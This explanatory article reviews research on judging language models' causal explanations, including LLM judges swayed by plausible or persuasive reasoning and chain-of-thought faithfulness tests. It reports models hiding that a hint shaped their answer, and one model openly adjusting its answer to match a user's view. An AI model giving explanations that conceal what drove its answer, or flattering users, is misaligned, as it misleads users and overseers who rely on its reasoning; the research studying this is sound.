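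Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 16 yes/no questions about whether the explanation went beyond the data, such as by naming an unsupported cause or inferring a psychological state. With an ordinary prompt, the average share of "yes" answers was 14–17%, depending on the dataset. On the three questions about causes, the rate was 30–39%. The overall average was lower partly because four other questions were about timing errors, which almost never occurred. An explanation that failed all three questions about causes and passed everything else would score only 19%. Typically, a model described the quiet day correctly and then blamed stress or fatigue, which nobody had measured.

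More data did not reliably help. In one dataset, adding phone use, calendars and deadlines left the average at 17%. In another, GPT-5 nano's score rose from 19% to 22% as it received more evidence. A model can build a story about stress around a deadline, even though the deadline doesn't show that the student was stressed. Instructing models to stay within the evidence reduced the averages to 8–10%.

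According to Zhu and colleagues, even a cautious explanation such as "This could reflect fatigue" goes too far if nothing in the data bears on fatigue. This seems too strict for the ordinary prompt, which asked what may have caused the unusual day. A model that lists possible causes and labels them as guesses has done what the user wanted. The grading is also less certain than the size of the audit suggests. Two of the researchers graded 100 explanations and agreed 75% of the time on whether there was any overreach. That tested whether people could apply the questions consistently, but not whether Claude applied them correctly.

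An unsupported explanation can also be true, since the student may well have been stressed. *DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) can check both truth and support because it deliberately breaks a working data system, for example by making the system use the previous day's exchange rates. A dashboard then shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, without any error message. A model has to find the faulty part, using tools that record what it inspects.

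Seven proprietary models named the right cause 48% of the time on average. In 18% of those correct diagnoses, also on average, the model had inspected less than half of the reference path of evidence. A grader who looked only at the answers would have given these diagnoses full credit. Kwok and colleagues point out that their measure can be unfair to a model that found the cause by another valid route. Opening a table also doesn't prove that the model's answer depended on it.

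### Checking formal answers by derivation

If a model writes its causal answer as a formula, a program can check it without judging the prose. In the example of the street of basements, P(flood | battery) is the 90% chance of a flood among houses that have a battery. P(flood | do(battery)), where "do" marks an intervention, is the 50% chance of a flood if somebody installs a battery in every house.

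Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for rewriting such formulas. Each applies only if the causal graph meets a certain condition:

1. One can add or remove an observation that carries no further information about the outcome.
2. One can exchange an intervention for an observation if, given what else is known, the variable and the outcome are connected only through the variable's own effects.
3. One can add or remove an intervention that doesn't affect the outcome.

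By the third rule, P(flood | do(battery), do(repaint)) equals P(flood | do(battery)), because paint has no effect on flooding. A grader that compared the formula's text with a reference would wrongly reject one of these two equivalent formulas. The second rule doesn't allow P(flood | battery) to replace P(flood | do(battery)), because low ground affects both batteries and floods. The replacement is valid if the formula also conditions on the height of the ground.

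In *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) present DoVerifier, a program that searches for a sequence of such steps and standard probability rules connecting the model's formula to the reference. They tested it on CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions with known graphs. The table shows the percentage of answers each method accepted.

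| Model that answered | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 60 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 80 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemma 7B | 80 | 58 | 84 |

For Mistral 7B, more than a third of the answers were valid but didn't match the reference. GPT-4o was an unreliable judge even in simple cases. It accepted only 66% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's answers, although 88% matched the reference, so it must have rejected many answers that were identical to the reference.

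A derivation depends on the accuracy of its graph, which may come from the model itself. If a model's graph of the street leaves out the effect of low ground on who buys batteries, the second rule permits the invalid exchange, and the 90% figure is mistaken for the effect of fitting batteries. He and colleagues warn that a formally correct answer may be wrong in practice if the graph is inaccurate. Their notation covers only associations and interventions, so it can't express whether one basement would have stayed dry.

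Formal questions can have several correct answers too. A researcher estimating the effect of batteries from flood records has to choose which other variables to hold constant, and more than one choice may work. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) shows why the common method of sampling several answers and taking the most frequent one can fail in such cases. Suppose a model gives a valid answer 60% of the time, spread evenly over four different ones, and the same invalid answer the other 40%. Each valid answer then gets about 15% of the votes, so the invalid one wins.

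Their program, CALVER, checks each answer against the graph instead. On 126 problems with several valid answers, it selected a valid one 42.1% of the time, compared with about 30% for voting or a language model as judge. In a subset they audited, 11 of its 21 valid selections differed from the benchmark's listed answer, so a grader relying on that answer alone would have marked those 11 wrong. The benchmark supplied the graph for these problems, but a question about a world without smartphones comes with no graph, and people who disagree about the answer may well disagree about the graph too.

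## Can a judge tell a correct explanation from a plausible one?

A program can't derive an explanation written in ordinary prose, so a person or a model has to judge whether it is correct. GPT-5.4's grades on WhatIfBench agreed fairly well with people's, but they could also agree because both reward the same plausible stories. A better test uses explanations that all sound reasonable, when the tester already knows which are correct.

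### What an explanation does to a verdict

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a test, JUPE, which uses questions about images. The main set has 180 questions about medical scans, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen models then judged its answers from the image and the question, without an answer key. Each model saw each answer several times, alone and with different texts attached. The table shows the average percentage of answers they rejected.

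| Text attached to the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| A plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| The reasoning GPT-5.4 mini wrote with its answer | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Generic filler that fits any question | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5 | 54.0 |

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including flattery and threats, but worked no better than a plain justification. When judges had called a wrong answer "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted it 36–39% of the time once a supporting explanation was added. They accepted only 10% of such answers when generic filler was added instead, so random variation between runs can't explain much of the change.

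The judges were asked only whether each answer was correct, yet they rejected more than half of the right answers when the attached reasoning was about a different question. They evidently checked whether the reasoning supported the answer, and a plausible but false explanation passes that check.

### Less able or more willing?

The judges rejected fewer answers, both right and wrong, when an explanation was attached. They may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just more willing to accept any answer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence, distinguishes between these possibilities.

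The theory assumes that every answer gives the judge some impression of how right it looks. Right answers look better on average, but the two groups overlap, and the judge accepts any answer that looks better than a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average impressions of right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and a negative criterion means the judge leans towards accepting. If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of equal width, both numbers follow from the two rejection rates. Below, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

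```
sensitivity = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)
criterion   = [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)] / 2

No explanation:       z(0.424) = −0.192    z(0.233) = −0.729
                      sensitivity 0.54     criterion −0.46

Plain justification:  z(0.297) = −0.533    z(0.126) = −1.146
                      sensitivity 0.61     criterion −0.84
```

The threshold fell by 0.38 standard deviations, while sensitivity hardly changed. When Cai and colleagues analyzed each judge separately, they found an average shift of −0.39 in the threshold and +0.04 in sensitivity. The 95% confidence interval for the change in sensitivity runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest change in either direction remains possible. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3%, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones, so accuracy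 alone would have hidden the problem.

GPT-5.4 mini could write a coherent justification for its wrong answers too, and the judges gained little from reading its explanations. Being more willing to accept an answer because it has an explanation isn't always a mistake, since a good explanation would be evidence that the answer was right if wrong answers were harder to explain.

The averages depend heavily on eight open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. These models rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often. For the six proprietary models, the rejection rate fell only from 37.4% to 35.9% with a plain justification, and to 32.8% with the reasoning written alongside the answer.

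Two recent models did not follow the pattern. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 67.7% when they came with a plain justification. Its criterion moved by the same small amount for generic filler as for real explanations, so the content seems to have made no difference. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 28.1% to 38.5%, and it also rejected fewer right answers, so its sensitivity improved. But its sensitivity started at only 0.17, barely better than guessing, and even filler helped. On a second set of questions, about objects in photographs, Luna did accept wrong answers more readily when they came with explanations.

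These results probably understate how well a judge can do with more reasoning. The researchers set each model's reasoning to the lowest level available. At that level, GPT-5.4 rejected 35.4% of the wrong answers and correctly answered only 58.9% of the questions, although the researchers had kept only questions it answered correctly with extended reasoning. However, explanations still affected the verdicts when judges were asked to write out some reasoning first.

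### Right answers with faulty reasoning

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving a judge an answer key helps it check the reasoning as well as the answer. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write numbered-step solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. For each of the 237 solutions, they recorded whether the final answer was right and the first false step, if there was one.

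Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step, but most of these steps didn't invalidate the argument for the answer. Eight were part of abandoned attempts or were later corrected, seven were side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect the answer. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. In one, the question was whether putting a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a resonance frequency. The solution's answer, that the frequency falls, was correct, but the reason it gave was a decrease in amplitude, which is a different quantity. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

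Two out of 154 is a low rate, which suggests that a right answer to this kind of question is good evidence of a sound main argument. These physics questions required an exact answer, which is hard to reach by luck, and the researchers had removed questions that only tested recall. The same may not hold for causal questions with two possible answers, which are easier to guess.

Eight models then judged the solutions with and without seeing the answer key. When they saw the key, their prompt included a warning that a correct answer does not imply sound reasoning. Among solutions with a wrong answer, the share flagged as faulty rose by 30 percentage points with the key, and every judge then caught at least 85% of them. Among the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step, the share flagged fell from about 52% without the key to 44% with it. The confidence interval for this change runs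 from a 20-point fall to a 3-point rise, so the fall could be chance, and there is no evidence that the key helped.

Balanced accuracy, the usual summary score, can overstate how well a judge detects faulty reasoning. It averages the share of faulty solutions flagged and the share of sound ones passed, and it rose from 64% to 80%. A program that only compared final answers with the key would have scored 89%. It would flag the 83 solutions with wrong answers (78% of the 107 faulty ones) and pass all 130 sound ones, but it would miss all 24 solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

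Yeadon and colleagues then gave seven of the judges false keys. When the false key matched a solution's wrong answer, the judges flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than with the true key, and 39 points less often than with no key. Strong judges were affected too. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions without a key, but 19% with the false key. When a judge had found the exact false step without a key, it passed the solution 55% of the time after seeing the false key, compared with 1% after seeing the true one.

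The opposite swap produced false alarms. When the researchers paired 50 sound solutions with a wrong key, the judge's flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the judge blamed a particular step in the middle of the reasoning. A critique that names a specific step can therefore look like careful checking even when the key largely determined the verdict.

It is reasonable for a judge to defer somewhat to an answer key, since whether a solution matches a trusted answer is evidence about its reasoning. But of the 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a published answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. The finding about right answers with false steps is based on only 24 solutions, and for 16 of them the lead author settled where the first error was. The results with false keys are stronger, because the judges saw the same solution each time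 and only the key changed.

In the basement example, an answer key would say that the floor would have stayed dry with a battery. The model that assumed the 1,200 litres on the floor were all the water that came in also answers "dry". The key gives the judge no reason to look for the 600 litres in the pit, and might well discourage it from looking.

### People as judges

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who have to decide whether to believe a model but can't easily check it. The participants were high school graduates, and the problems were in mathematics, physics and chemistry, from a difficult Indian entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The five groups of 25 people differed only in what they were shown with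 the answer. The table adds the sensitivity and criterion calculated from the acceptance rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
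| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. Their figures support the first claim for one-sided explanations, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but not for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw the trace could tell right from wrong answers about as well as people who saw both sides. Unlike the two-sided explanations, the trace also made people readier to accept an answer.

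The two-sided version is still attractive where believing a wrong answer is harmful, because people in that group accepted the fewest wrong answers. But each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, and chance would often produce a difference about as large as the 7-point drop in accepted wrong answers. The study therefore gives a reason to try two-sided arguments but doesn't prove that they work.

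Participants also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only about 57% of the traces. The one-sided arguments, which people found most helpful, had played no part in how the AI reached its answers, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them afterward.

### Recognising a wrong mechanism

A judge can do well if it has something to compare the mechanism with. In *From Residuals to Reasons* (Rezaei and Krishnan, 2026), language models study a statistical model's errors, write a formula to correct them, and explain the mechanism behind the formula. One dataset records how much protein a test-tube mixture produces as the amounts of its ingredients vary. The language models typically explain that two ingredients, NAD and spermidine, increase production more together than separately, which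 fits published biochemistry.

As a control, the researchers shuffled the names of the ingredients and left the numbers alone. In one run, the system gave the same explanation about NAD and spermidine, although the columns with those names now held the amounts of folinic acid and a substance called HEPES. The explanation had been consistent with the biochemistry under the true labels, and it was now false but just as fluent. With shuffled names, the formulas still improved on the original statistical model's predictions, though by less than with the true names.

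Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Domain plausibility, or how well the stated mechanism fits textbook knowledge, averaged 3.9 for ordinary explanations and 2.4 for the ten with shuffled names. Readability barely changed (4.3 and 4.2), so the judges could tell a wrong mechanism from bad writing. The comparison is a little uneven, because the 40 ordinary explanations came from eight datasets and the ten shuffled ones came only from the protein data.

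On a larger set of 100 explanations with shuffled names, each model flagged between 55 and 69 as inconsistent with the true ingredients, and two people without expert knowledge flagged 80. Those rates alone don't show how well the raters could tell wrong explanations from correct ones, because that also depends on how many correctly labelled explanations they would have flagged. Rezaei and Krishnan suspect that the people flagged too many. The task also requires knowing the true ingredients. A judge who saw only the story about NAD and spermidine could not have said whether it was the true version or the false one, since both could use the same words.

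Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested more directly whether models notice a wrong reason behind a right answer. Each of ten models had to answer a question correctly but give a false explanation, without hinting that it was false. In their example, the reply correctly gave 4 as the answer to 2 + 2, but explained that the sum comes to five because a unit is carried over. Each model then read its own reply and had to say whether the reply gave the right answer for an incorrect or misleading reason.

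On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.58, meaning they said "yes" about 79% of the time. GPT-4o always said "yes" and Gemini 3 Pro did so about 95% of the time, but GPT-5 scored −0.05, no better than chance. When the task was to give an incomplete explanation instead of a false one, the models' average was also at chance.

High and low scores are both hard to interpret. The expected answer was always "yes", so a model that agreed with every question would score perfectly. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate a tendency to agree from real consistency. A low score might mean that a model overlooked its own false reasoning, or that it had failed to write a false explanation. A fairer test would also ask the same question about correct explanations, which would give both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate that signal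 detection needs.

### When judging works

Judges seem best at rejecting plausible but wrong explanations when they could have solved the problem themselves. JUPE includes 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges could answer 93% of these questions themselves, and they rejected 84% of the wrong answers, compared with 42% on the main set. Persuasive arguments lowered the rejection rate on the easy questions to 77%, though Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more lenient.

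More capable judges also did better on the physics solutions. Without an answer key, Fable 5 flagged 73% of the faulty solutions and passed 96% of the sound ones. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, flagged 68% of the faulty ones but passed only 38% of the sound ones, so its objections were weak evidence of an error. In the study of high school graduates, with no explanation to read, people who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80% of answers correctly, while those who said they couldn't solve the problem judged 47% correctly.

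Instructions help less reliably. Cai and colleagues tried five additions to the prompt with ten of their judges. Telling a judge to be conservative about accepting answers increased its rejection of wrong ones by a quarter on average, and telling it to work out its own answer first increased it by about an eighth. With either instruction, judges still accepted right answers more often, on average, than they did without explanations. But the first instruction raised one model's rejection of wrong answers by 23 points and lowered another's by one point, so it would have to be tested on each judge.

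The judge should also have to say where the reasoning goes wrong before it sees any key. It can flag a faulty solution for the wrong reason, just as a model can get the right answer through the wrong mechanism. With the true key, the judges of the physics solutions flagged 84% of the faulty ones but named the first false step in only 38%. The exact step is partly a matter of opinion, since the physicists and the models that helped label the errors chose the same one only about half the time when both named a step.

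A tester can look for this defect by varying the story, as with other models. For the basement, the tester could write two explanations of equal length and quality, one blaming the power cut and the other a storm that overwhelmed a working pump. The judge sees each explanation with the original story, and then with a version in which the power stayed on and the rain was heavier. A judge that checks the mechanism against the story will accept a different explanation each time. One that responds to the writing, or only to the total of 1,200 litres, will give the same verdicts for both stories.

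## Does the written explanation show what produced the model's answer?

A judge can check a model's explanation against the story to see whether it is correct, but this doesn't show that the model used it to reach its answer. A model that got its answer some other way can write the same calculation, word for word, as one that worked the answer out. Researchers therefore change the question or the reasoning and check whether the model's next answer fits its explanation.

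### Adding a hint

One test adds a hint that shouldn't change the model's answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If a model answers A without the note and B with it, the note probably made the difference, and a faithful explanation of the second answer should mention it. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) ran this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%.

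Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that such tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short text has to leave out most of a model's computation. Many chains of thought that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness, more than half of them in some models. Models named the hint far more often when allowed to generate more text, up to 90% of the time in some settings. Zaman and Srivastava also separated the influence that passes through the written steps from the influence that bypasses them, and found that a hint can change the answer through the written steps even if the model never names it.

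In the basement example, the battery question might come with a remark that the owner's plumber thinks the floor would have flooded anyway. The model writes that the storm must have been too heavy for the pump and answers "still wet", although it would have answered "dry" without the remark. The remark led the model to assume a heavy storm, and that assumption led to the answer, so the written step helped produce it. The explanation leaves out the remark, but on Lewis's view, omitting the start of a causal history doesn't make the rest of it false.

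Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that a hint's absence from the explanation doesn't prove that the stated reasoning played no part in producing the answer. But the omission is serious, because a reader would think that something in the story pointed to a heavy storm, and would wrongly expect the model to give the same answer without the plumber's remark.

Hint tests also cover only the factor the tester planted, and they work only if that factor changes the model's answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that the tests are becoming less useful because hints change newer models' answers less often. That may be true of the strongest models, but it isn't true of all recent ones. The hints used for training in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) changed 35% of the answers that OpenAI's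 open-weight model gpt-oss-120b gave to a set of exam questions.

### Changing the written reasoning

Researchers can also change the chain of thought without changing the question. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. One cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and makes the model answer immediately, and another replaces the whole text with dots. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the missing text. Testers can also swap in reasoning that leads to a different answer, or keep the reasoning and swap the question. An answer that depends only on the reasoning should change in the first case and stay the same in the second.

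These tests measure whether the answer depends on the written explanation, which isn't quite the same as whether the explanation describes what the model did. A model that can do an easy sum without writing anything down may still accurately describe how it does it.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) used flawed reasoning to test models on 7,186 problems in mathematics, code, law and other fields. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a passage with a subtle mistake that led to a particular wrong answer. They put this passage at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They counted only cases in which the passage contradicted the model's original conclusion.

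A model passed if it met three conditions. First, its original reasoning and answer had to agree. Second, its output after the insertion had to agree with the inserted passage or point out a specific flaw that justified departing from it. Third, the insertion had to change either the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its final answer. The table applies these conditions to a model that originally concluded "dry" in its reasoning and then received a passage claiming that the storm had overwhelmed the pump.

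| What the model does next | Output agrees, or names the flaw | Something changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on the passage and answers "still wet" | Yes | Yes | Faithful |
| Builds on the passage, then answers "dry" without comment | No | Yes | Unfaithful |
| Points out that the pump had no power and answers "dry" | Yes | No | Unfaithful |

The last verdict seems wrong. When a model finds the planted mistake, explains it and returns to its original answer, that is no sign that its reasoning is disconnected from its answer. The model fails only because the definition requires the answer to change.

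Across 12 open-weight models, 49.7% of the cases were unfaithful by this definition. The problem with the definition probably inflates this figure but can't explain all of it, since most failures came from outputs that were incoherent after the insertion. Models passed 24% of the time on code and 28% on mathematics, compared with 70% on legal questions. Han and colleagues think this is because a model has to correct a mistake in code or mathematics before it can finish, and often does so silently.

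Larger models didn't reliably pass more often. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B passed 73% of the time and the smaller Qwen3-8B 42%, but gpt-oss-120b passed 27.5% and the smaller gpt-oss-20b 32%. Training seems to matter more than size. In two families of small models, those trained only to imitate worked examples passed about 60% of the time. Further training that rewarded correct final answers lowered this to 46% in one family and 51% in the other. Such rewards don't depend on whether the model's reasoning is consistent with its answer.

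Wang and colleagues instead trained models to follow whatever reasoning they were given, and stopped them from looking back at the question while writing the answer. Averaged over their settings, faithfulness scores were 37% higher than with the best earlier methods. But the model still reads the question while it writes the reasoning, and its internal state at that point can carry information that never appears in the words, so the answer could still depend on something a reader can't see.

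### Predicting the answer to a changed question

If an explanation gives the model's real reason, it should help us predict how the model will answer related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, called this property counterfactual simulatability. In their example, GPT-4 said that a BLT sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca and explained that most people in Morocco avoid pork for religious reasons. From this sensible explanation, a reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said that it isn't.

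To measure this, a language model writes changed questions related to the explanation. A reader then works out which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each one, and the researchers discard the questions for which it implies nothing. They score the rest in two ways:

```
precision  = questions the model answers as the reader inferred
             / questions for which the explanation implies an answer

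generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of those questions
```

Suppose a model says that a battery would have kept the basement dry and explains: "The pump can remove 40 litres a minute and only 30 came in, so it only needed power." The table lists four changed versions of the question.

| Changed question | Implied answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Would a generator have kept the floor dry? | Yes | Yes |
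| Would a battery have kept it dry if 35 litres a minute had come in? | Yes | Yes |
| Would a battery have kept it dry if 70 litres a minute had come in? | No | Yes |
| Did the owner have insurance? | None | No |

The insurance question does not count, and the model gives the implied answer to two of the other three, so precision is 2/3. The miss is informative because a model that relied only on the assumption that batteries prevent floods would answer "yes" to all three. To calculate generality, suppose the questions about 35 and 70 litres have a similarity of 0.9, since they differ in one number, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the generator question. The average is 0.5, so generality is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. An explanation that implies answers only to near-copies of one question would have lower generality.

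On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made models defend the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. They also had people rate how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had a correlation of only about 0.02 with precision, so they gave almost no indication of whether an explanation would predict the model's behaviour.

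If the changed questions are badly chosen, even perfect precision doesn't show that an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Suppose the model that overlooked the pit gave the correct calculation as its explanation. A reader would correctly predict all its answers about pumps, even though the model had reached them another way. Like a test of the answers, this test therefore needs variations for which different methods would give different answers.

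### With and without the explanation

Precision also has no baseline, and a reader can often guess a model's next answer without any explanation, especially if the question has barely changed. More recent studies therefore have the reader predict twice, once with the explanation and once without.

Mayne and colleagues did this with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions came from real records, for example about whether a patient has heart disease, and the paired records differed in at most two features. Five other models predicted the answers. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

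```
gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)
       / (1 − accuracy without)
```

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped. But for 6–15% of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

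In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and steering it into four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not intervening. When the men and women were swapped, it steered the car into the men, so the principle can't have been the whole reason for its first choice.

An explanation might help simply because it contains useful information about the task. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The table shows the gain for each family's three strongest models.

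| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The differences are consistent but small. Another model's explanation provided 88–95% of the benefit, although it can't have reported what the first model did. The original explanations may still be faithful, because different models may rely on similar considerations, but most of the 35% gain isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

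Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found the same pattern with three small models that answered questions about short passages. When GPT-5 mini saw a model's chain of thought, the share of that model's next answers it predicted exactly rose by 18–24 percentage points. Explanations written after the answer raised it by only 3–4 points. But chains of thought from Meta's Llama 3 8B, which raised the share by 24 points for Llama's own answers, also raised it by an average of 18 points for the other two models' answers. In one example, the reasoning included the observation that no "Office of Eastern Medicine" appears in the passage. Whichever model wrote the reasoning, that observation would help anyone predict how a careful reader would answer.

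People may benefit less from explanations than models do. In an earlier study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to changed questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be due to chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that turned out to be irrelevant. Two language models that acted as readers improved by about 15 and 31 percentage points, so results from automated readers can't simply be assumed to hold for people.

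### Asking the model to change its own answer

If a model can identify what its answer depends on, it should be able to change the question so that its own answer changes. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) tested this with seven open-weight models. In one problem, Ken puts 2 pounds of jelly beans in a box, adds enough brownies to triple the weight, adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and then doubles the weight with gummy worms. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly gave the final weight as 16 pounds. The researchers then told it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25.

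```
original:          (2 × 3 + 2) × 2   = 16
model's revision:  (3 × 3 + 2) × 2   = 22
what would work:   (3.5 × 3 + 2) × 2 = 25
```

The model changed the first 2 to a 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When it solved the revised problem, it answered 26, so its prediction matched neither the correct answer nor the one it gave.

With a plain prompt, the revised mathematics problem led to the target answer in only 0–13% of cases, depending on the model. This is weak evidence about self-knowledge because the models had to answer without writing out any working, so a model could identify which number matters and still get the sum wrong. On classifying film reviews as positive or negative, which requires no arithmetic, six of the seven models succeeded at least 84% of the time.

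The model also has to answer the revised question in a new conversation, because its original answer could otherwise bias the new one (*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, 2025). In tests by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, one Mistral model never reached the target on the mathematics problems in a new conversation, but did so 86% of the time when it could still see its earlier answer and the request for a particular target. It may have just repeated the number it had been told to aim for.

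The paper's figures mostly show larger models doing better than smaller ones, although its text says the smaller models tended to do better. With the plain prompt, the larger model of a family did better in 12 of 18 comparisons. That agrees with *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), which found that larger models' edits changed their own decisions more often. When researchers had models first pick out the words that had led to their decision, the edits became smaller and closer to the ones people would make. But those edits changed the decision less often, so an edit that looks more convincing can reveal less about the model.

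### Training models to give predictive explanations

Simulatability can also serve as a training target. Hase and Potts call their method counterfactual simulation training, and its main version uses hints:

1. The model answers a question with a hint and the same question without it.
2. A second model reads the reasoning from the hinted version and predicts the answer to the version without the hint.
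3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the hint affected it. It tries up to ten times, until the prediction is right.
4. Training makes the reasoning that led to right predictions more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. Then the process starts again.

The training rewards reasoning that reveals when the model has followed a hint, but doesn't discourage it from following hints. In one example, a woman asked whether it had been wrong to eat the last donut, which her husband was saving, and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion but justified its "no" by calling the matter minor. After training, it reasoned that eating the donut was inconsiderate, then wrote that it would adjust its answer to match her view, and again answered "no".

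Hase and Potts scored the second model on how well it detected a hint's influence. The score is the geometric mean of the share of influenced answers it detected and the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identified. Rates of 25% and 100%, for example, would give √(0.25 × 1), or 50%. On the exam questions, training raised the score for gpt-oss-120b by 35 points. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Training also helped with hints not used in training, and it worked much better than asking for faithful reasoning.

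The gains were far smaller for ordinary changed questions, such as asking for the least instead of the most, where predictions improved by about two points. On two of the four datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming more consistent rather than its reasoning becoming more informative. Training on hints didn't carry over to changed questions, or the reverse. Training on hints also hardly helped with hints that argue against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect, where the score rose only from 53% to 57%. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points.

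Most likely, the model learned to report a particular kind of influence rather than its reasons in general. Such reports would still help detect when a model is flattering its users, but they would be of little use for finding out whether its answer took the pit into account.

### How much a single run can show

All these tests compare answers, but a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, therefore argue that a single run is not decisive evidence of faithfulness. Removing a comma can change the result, and asking for an explanation can affect the answer.

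A model might answer the battery question "dry" 70% of the time and "still wet" 30% of the time, whatever the plumber says. If a tester asks once without the plumber's remark and once with it, there is a 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% chance that the answer will switch from "dry" to "still wet". The tester would then think the remark caused the switch and count an explanation that left it out as unfaithful, although the remark had no effect.

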